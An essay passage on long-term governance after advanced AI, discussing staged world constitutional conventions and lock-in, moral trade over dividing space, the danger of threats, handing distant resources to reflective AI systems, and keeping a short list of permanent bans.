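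A world that can't agree to reflect for centuries might still reach a long reflection in stages. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) imagines that the country leading in AI calls a constitutional convention as soon as it has AI that is safe and as capable as a human. Representatives from every country have one month to write a constitution that settles, among other things, who gets the resources of space and what rights AI systems have. If a month is too short, they can adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. Each round would let people decide how much more time they need, with better advice than they had before. MacAskill thinks the process might take months, or thousands of years if people insist on doing the thinking themselves.

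The first step is much easier to imagine than a centuries-long pause, though a month is a short time for it. The convention that wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 took nearly four months, with 55 delegates from 12 states that shared a language and had recently fought a war together. Soares also writes in *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* that design by committee would not go well, judging by how committee-driven institutions work today.

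The same series of small steps could produce a freeze. In lock-in escape velocity, for example, a government uses each period of secure power to gain a longer one. MacAskill adds that entrenchment can become deeper as well as longer. A group might at first want only to stay in power, and start fixing laws and values later. The whole world might even agree on a few minimal norms that led, one reasonable step at a time, to a much more complete lock-in that nobody had planned. The point of no return could come well before anyone had the means to make a regime last indefinitely.

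Jacob Watts, commenting on the post, objects that conventions of ever greater length look like a gradual slide into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. The arithmetic supports this. If a one-month meeting led to a constitution that lasted a year, and each later constitution lasted twelve times as long as the one before, the fourth would last 1,728 years and the fifth more than 20,000, which is longer than MacAskill's original Long Reflection.

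Watts also points out that a ruler who gathers power wants the same thing throughout, so it is easy to see why each success leads to another, whereas the delegates' motives would change as they deliberated. MacAskill hopes that a little reflection would show them how much more they needed, but it might equally convince them that they had finished, or lead them to enjoy running the world. Another commenter, OscarD, expects people who want fast technological progress to see a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one, which could make even the month hard to agree on. OscarD doesn't think supporters should hide the longer plan to avoid this.

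The best guide to which kind of series people are in is probably what happens if nobody acts when the term ends. Britain's income tax is still legally temporary. Robert Peel revived it in 1842 for three years, and it lapses every April unless Parliament renews it, which Parliament has always done because the government could not manage without the money. By contrast, the American constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and a ban took effect on the first day allowed. The protection expired without a vote, leaving its opponents free to act.

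A temporary world constitution could easily resemble the tax. If letting it expire would leave nobody in charge of nuclear weapons or AI, delegates would have to renew it even if they disliked it. They could reduce the pressure by agreeing in advance on a tolerable fallback, such as a return to national laws, and by having different people decide on each renewal. They could also cap the length of any future term, but the cap would work only if later conventions could not repeal it, which brings back the lock-in paradox.

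### Dividing resources and trading

People who will never agree could divide what they have and live by different values. The boundaries and the rules for enforcing contracts would stay fixed, while values could change freely within each territory. One community's mistakes would then do less damage to the others.

Trade could make such a division much better than it first appears. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges after which both sides think the world is a better place or that they have better met their moral obligations. Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025) argues that even pro-life and pro-choice campaigners could make such deals. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering.

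MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine environmentalists who mainly want to preserve natural ecosystems and utilitarians who want to spread joy as widely as possible. Suppose the environmentalists would give a perfect future 100 points, 90 for how people use nearby space and 10 for how they use distant space. The utilitarians would give 1 point for nearby space and 99 for distant space, because most of the room is there. If each group controls half of each region and uses it in its own way, each gets 50 points. If they trade so that the environmentalists control all of nearby space and the utilitarians all of distant space, the environmentalists get 90 points and the utilitarians 99.

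A small minority can gain even more. Suppose the utilitarians control only 1 per cent of each region, which gives them 1 point. Their 1 per cent of nearby space is worth 0.9 points to the environmentalists, who would give up as much as 9 per cent of distant space for it. The utilitarians could then end up with nearly 10 points. If all of distant space were worth only 0.1 points to the environmentalists, they would gain by trading their whole share of it for the utilitarians' share of nearby space, and the utilitarians would go from 1 point to 99.

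This is a reason to spread power widely. If one person in a hundred has the best values, a ruling group of ten people picked at random has a 90 per cent chance of including none of them, while a group of a thousand has less than a one in 20,000 chance. On average, people with the best values hold 1 per cent of the power either way. But if 1 per cent is enough to strike a very good bargain, having it for certain is far better than gambling on 10 per cent or nothing. In practice rulers are not picked at random, and people who seek power may have worse values than most.

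Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that groups with different values may all do better on average by compromising than by fighting for everything. In the paper's first example, each side has an even chance of winning a war, so fighting is worth an average of at most 50 points to either side, before counting the damage. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a mixture of partial agreement and trade the most likely route to a nearly ideal future. They expect advanced AI to remove some of today's obstacles by making contracts impossible to break and negotiation very easy.

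However, the gains depend on people wanting different things. If both groups cared only about distant galaxies, and valued each additional galaxy as much as the last, any galaxy one side gained would be an equal loss to the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill fear that such preferences will become common once people are rich enough to have satisfied all their other preferences. Some people might, for example, want to collect as many galaxies as they can.

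Groups like these could still gain if one project served them both. Suppose one side values only bliss and the other only wisdom, and they could create minds that were 80 per cent as blissful and 80 per cent as wise as the best specialised minds. By pooling their resources to create these minds, each side would get 80 per cent of what it could achieve with all the resources, compared with 50 per cent if they split them evenly. But two groups that agree on the importance of worship and disagree about which god to worship may have no such project, and each might find it easier to trade with an environmentalist than with the other.

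The first division of star systems also matters for a very long time. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that if star systems are easy to defend, their final distribution would depend heavily on the original one, even after much trading. Animals and newly built digital minds would start with nothing to trade, so they would depend on patrons willing to bargain for them. Such patrons might achieve a lot if the other side had to give up little to treat these beings better, but they could not bargain for beings whose existence or suffering no one had noticed.

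### Threats

A group can also gain by threatening to do things that others hate. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over his resources. If he gives in, he has less left for what he values. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer only because he cared about them. Trade leaves both sides at least as well off as if they had never met, but this threat leaves Bob worse off.

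Even rare threats could do enormous damage. Suppose a given amount of resources can do a hundred times as much harm as good. If groups spent 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats, the harm would cancel out all the good people did with the other 99 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their share to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

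A rule against threats seems an obvious thing to fix permanently, though Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that the system would last. Groups that expected to gain from threats would have a reason to stay outside it. The rule would also have to distinguish threats, such as promising to fill a planet with tortured animals, from hard bargaining, such as refusing to sell the planet. Dividing up the universe therefore requires at least one rule that applies inside everyone's borders.

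### Current values nearby, other values far away

One proposal would divide the universe by distance. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal essay published by Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) suggests that humans keep the solar system and a large share of other resources. AI systems that keep revising their values through careful ethical reflection would decide how to use the rest. Most people's moral concerns are about what happens on or near Earth, but nearly all resources are far away, so this division could mostly satisfy both common sense and a more demanding morality. If the AI systems found that there were no moral facts, they would act like a parliament in which each moral theory held seats in proportion to how many people would accept it after ideal reflection.

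In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse describes two camps that might be interested in such a deal. One thinks a great future must be recognisably human in its values, and the other thinks it must be radically different from humanity today. He says the two camps may be able to trade.

The proposal is unclear about what would stay fixed nearby. If the agreement gives the region to humans, their values can drift, and their descendants may one day want the distant galaxies after all. If it requires the region to keep current values, it is a content freeze over a smaller territory, with all the same problems. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that people might keep making serious moral mistakes in their own region and thinks this would be worth it for the sake of everything else, but the victims of those mistakes, such as a digital mind mistreated on Mars, would have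 less reason to accept the bargain.

The distant part could go wrong too. The essay acknowledges that people might be horrified if the best use of space turned out to be an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. It recommends a legal process for humans to take back control if the handover happens early. That could work while the AI systems were still nearby, but an order to stop would take 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, so humans would have to decide before the ships left.

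### A short list of permanent bans

Bentham's Bulldog expects people to care little about distant space as long as nobody uses it for something ghastly, such as giant torture chambers. This suggests permanently banning only outcomes that almost everyone rejects, perhaps including torture, slavery, carrying out threats, and killing everyone. Everything else could change, including people's reasons for supporting the bans.

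Such a list would not need a complete survey of values. Surveyors can't show that one set of values is the best unless they know that no missing candidate would beat it, but to justify a ban on torture chambers, they need only be confident that no set of values worth adopting would call for any. They can rule out a whole class of candidates this way without listing its members. The ban still relies on premise 2, because people have to judge values they have never seen, but it relies on that premise much less than a final ranking would.

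But nearly universal rejection is not enough to justify a ban. Gallup found that only 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94 per cent did in 2021. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a majority might ban the best things without realising how good they are. They point out that most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which arguably give some of the most intense pleasure money can buy. A permanent ban on strange states of mind might seem prudent to people who had never experienced them, but it could rule out most of the future's potential value.

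It would help to limit the list of prohibitions to things that their victims would refuse. The list would then include torture and slavery but leave out drugs and unusual marriages, such as those Americans disapproved of in 1958, because those couples wanted to marry. This test fails for minds designed to welcome their own mistreatment, which may be the minds that most need protection.

The list should also be short. If each ban has an independent 1 per cent chance of being a serious mistake, a list of ten has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one such mistake, and a list of a hundred has a 63 per cent chance. Even if a ban is good, the meaning of its words may become unclear. Someone would have to decide whether erasing Mara's copies at the end of the day counted as killing, so a permanent ban also needs a permanent way of interpreting it.

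People could make the bans very hard to repeal instead of permanent, for example by requiring nine tenths of voters to agree to a repeal in each of ten successive centuries. Support based on persuasive nonsense would be unlikely to last that long, but support based on a real discovery might. Minds wronged by a ban would have to wait at least nine hundred years for its repeal. The delay would hardly matter for a ban on killing everyone, since a society that kept the ban too long could still lift it later, but extinction could not be undone.
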